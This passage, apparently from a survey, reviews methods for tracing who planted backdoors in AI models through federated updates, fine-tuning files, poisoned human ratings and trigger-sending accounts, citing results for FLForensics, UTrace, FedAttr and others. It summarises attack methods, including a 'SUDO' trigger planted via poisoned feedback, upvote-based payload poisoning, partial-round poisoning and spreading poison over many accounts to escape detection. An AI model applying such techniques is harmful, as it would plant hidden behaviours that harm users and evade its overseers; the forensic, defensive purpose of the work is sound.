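- The loss changes in a straight line for small changes in the weights.
- Everyone takes part in every saved round, and the unrelated input is a real example of y.

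The rankings follow almost directly from these assumptions, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. The theorems don't bound the number of false accusations or prove that the clusters will separate.

The tests of FLForensics used four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them attackers. FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other four, it accused at most three honest participants and missed at most two attackers.

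Attackers could hide by poisoning only some rounds. When each attacker poisoned any given round with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, but the attack success rate fell from 68% to 20%. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for the attacker. However, a 20% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can repeat a request, as with the agents Hu and colleagues trained.

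The stored records took between 3 and 22 gigabytes, but the models were tiny. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, saving updates from 100 participants over 150 rounds would take about 240 terabytes. If the participants used LoRA to train only 20 million added weights, the updates would take about 600 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues note that developers of code-completion models don't keep the gradients that federated tracing usually requires.

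### Tracing when the server can't read the data

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses a stricter form of joint training. Each data owner splits its data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and sends them to different servers, which train the model together without any server seeing the data.

UTrace gives each training example z the score

I(z) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(∇ℓ(θₜ; z), ∇ℓ(θₜ; ẑ))

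Here ẑ is the reported error, θₜ is the model at saved step t, and ηₜ is the learning rate. The cosine is near 1 when training on z would push the weights in the direction that makes the error more likely. An owner's score is the average of its k highest example scores. Suppose an owner has 5,000 examples, and the 50 poisoned ones score 0.8 while the rest score 0. Averaging all 5,000 scores gives 0.008, but averaging the top 32 gives 0.8. Setting k = 32 worked well for several attacks on small images.

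An older method, Camel, makes the model forget one owner's data and checks whether the error disappears. This can fail when several owners hold the same poison, as can retraining without one supplier's data. UTrace's scores don't depend on the number of copies.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on two sets of images, a set of malware files and a set of film reviews. The table shows the share of malicious owners it found among ten owners in one of the image sets, with a threshold chosen to falsely accuse 0.1% of honest owners:

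| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels on a group of similar images | 72% | 24% |
| Slight changes to images, no trigger, correct labels | 50% | 0% |
| Slight changes to images, hidden trigger, correct labels | 35% | 0.2% |

An attacker who spreads subtle poison over several accounts can therefore expect to escape.

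UTrace stores compressed gradients from the model's last layers, so the owners can delete their data after training. Storing 1,000 numbers per gradient for 80,000 examples at ten saved steps would take about 3.2 gigabytes. Preparing the records for 50,000 small images took 374 hours under the weaker of two security settings, because computing on split data is slow. Each trace then took less than a minute on a fast network.

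Both teams tested only classifiers, not large language models that write text.

### Tests on language models

*FedGraph* (2026) found that existing trojan attacks on language models remain highly effective in federated fine-tuning. Because the attackers share a goal, their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. FedGraph uses this difference to block poison during training, not to trace it afterwards.

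*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) contains the closest thing to a tracing test. Ten participants fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and three of them used watermarked documents in breach of a licence. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text that a model learns in training. The original FLForensics flagged nobody, because its clustering fails with so few participants. A version with different clustering found 33% to 100% of the three, depending on the set-up, but also flagged 19% to 24% of the others. This is a harsh test of FLForensics, which was built to find attackers, because none of the participants was attacking the model.

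FedAttr, the paper's own method, did much better. It is designed for secure aggregation, in which the server sees only sums of several participants' updates. The server gets a noisy estimate of one participant's update by comparing sums that include it with sums that don't. It then adds the estimate to the shared model and measures how much the watermark score rises. After five rounds, FedAttr had found all three participants and flagged nobody else. When the participants' data differed greatly, it found only 67%.

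Measuring how far a participant's score rises above the shared model's own score is essential. When Zhang and colleagues used the participants' actual updates without subtracting the shared model's score, at least 57% of the innocent participants looked guilty, because the shared model already carried the watermark. A trojan could cause the same mistake, since everyone who trains a poisoned shared model sends back a version that contains the trojan.

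A provider with a confirmed trigger could try measuring the attack success rate instead of the watermark. Nobody has tested this, and FedAttr assumes that participants send honest updates.

The server may also be the source of the poisoning, so records that only the server controls can't rule it out. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a malicious server can use participants' updates to reconstruct text resembling their data, then use that text to plant a trojan.

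### Fine-tuning customers

A provider normally saves each customer's fine-tuned weights separately and uses them only for requests to that customer's model. Poisoned examples in an uploaded file therefore usually affect only that customer and its product's users. The fine-tuning job record links the model to the file and the account, but it doesn't show who wrote the examples, which might have come from a contractor or a public dataset.

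The separation fails if the provider trains a shared model on customers' files or combines weights from several customers. Training another model on the outputs of one customer's model could also spread the poison, and work on subliminal learning suggests that it can sometimes spread through text that looks harmless.

Someone who supplies data to several companies can prepare a test that needs only API access. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hide pairs of invisible character sequences in documents. If prompting a fine-tuned model with the first sequence produces the second, the model probably trained on the marked documents. The method worked when marked documents made up as little as 0.25% of the fine-tuning data. A supplier could give each company a different mark and find out whose copy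 reached the model, but stripping invisible characters from the text would remove the marks.

### People whose ratings train the model

When many people's feedback is used to train one model, one person's poisoned feedback can affect everyone who uses it. Usually, a reward model first learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

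Poisoning 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was scoring harmful answers higher more often than not. Getting the trojan into the language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, because the attacker does not control the scores in the final training stage. These models had 7 and 13 billion parameters.

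*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) had less success attacking a method that trains the language model directly on people's preferences. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model.

In the data Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers to it. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, which would make the attack harder. It would also give an investigator two accounts to compare.

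An ordinary chat user can attempt something similar with the thumbs-up button. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who asked the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, one of which was the payload, and who upvoted the payload whenever it appeared. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned.

After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It still gave its normal answer to open questions about the animal. Insecure code spread more easily, and 60% of the model's open-ended solutions turned off a website's certificate check. Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, at least in multiple-choice tests.

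In this attack, the attacker has to write the payload into the prompt, so a provider that knows the payload can search its rated chats for it. A single account that cast all 200 votes would stand out, but if the votes came from 200 accounts, the provider would have to look for other links between them, such as shared payment details or similar wording.

### Users who send the trigger

Request logs show who sent a trigger and when, but innocent people can send one too. In the coding assistant, the trigger is a customer's name, so that customer's own programmers would send it all the time. If 2,000 accounts have sent the name and one of them belongs to the attacker, an account picked at random from that list has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the attacker's. The attacker may not be on the list, because victims can activate the trojan by sending the trigger themselves.

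A long random string is better evidence, since nobody is likely to type it by accident. But someone could paste a document that contains it, or find it by studying the model. *Competition Report* describes a 2024 contest in which entrants searched for triggers that others had planted. One entrant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Another team found a string that worked better than that trigger on the same model and shared no tokens with it.

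An account that used a secret trigger string before anyone had reported it deserves a closer look. The user probably knew the trigger, but they could have learned it from whoever planted it.

### How an innocent client gets the blame

An attacker can run many accounts, which may cost very little where anyone can sign up. Doing so weakens both the tracing and the assumption that most clients are honest. UTrace assumes that fewer than half of the data owners are malicious, and Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics with at most 40% attackers.

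Attackers can also steal accounts. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which foreign agents steal the login details of several pretraining engineers. The access logs would then point to the engineers.

Copied data is harder to deal with because an honest client might download a public dataset without knowing that someone has poisoned it. FLForensics and UTrace measure a client's influence on the error, and poisoned data has the same influence whoever supplies it. To tell an honest client from an attacker, the provider would need to know where the client got the data.

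As with CodeTracer, someone could file a false report to frame a rival. Rose and colleagues assume that reports are honest. Jia and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Their check for ordinary mistakes wrongly passed 2% of them. At that rate, someone who submitted 1,000 ordinary mistakes would get about 20 through, and each could lead to an accusation.

As with suspicious files, the provider should reproduce the error and then retrain without the flagged clients before punishing anyone. In one case, retraining without the clients that FLForensics had flagged cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

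### Records a provider would have to keep

| Record | What it helps to establish | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source, supplier, date and hash of every training file | Where a suspicious example came from | Low, unless the provider also keeps the file |
| Federated updates and saved models | How much each participant contributed to an error | Updates can reveal participants' private data |
| Ratings, with the prompt, answer and account | Who rewarded the payload | Chats may contain personal information |
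| Request logs | Who knew the trigger, and when | The same, usually for many more people |
| Staff access to data, weights and training code | Whether someone inside, or using an insider's account, made a change | Close monitoring of employees |

A hash lets the provider confirm that a file is the one it trained on, but the provider needs the file itself to search for poison. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of training data and its origins, along with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

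*When the Aggregator Cheats* found that federated updates can be used to reconstruct text like the participants' own, which makes the updates sensitive. Jia and colleagues argue that storing them adds no risk if an intruder is already in the server when training starts, since the intruder could copy them anyway. Storage adds risk when someone breaks in after training. UTrace reduces exposure by reporting a score for each owner instead of each example, because example scores could help someone work out whether a particular record was in the data.

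*DebugLM* (2026) proposes putting some of this record into the model by training it to learn tags that link its behaviour to particular datasets. This could help a provider narrow its search to one dataset, but the provider would still need a separate record of who supplied it.

The provider also has to decide how long to keep its ratings and request logs. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, the developer discovers the trojan about nine months after release. If it had deleted these records after 30 days, it would have no record of who rewarded the payload or used the trigger more than 30 days before the discovery.
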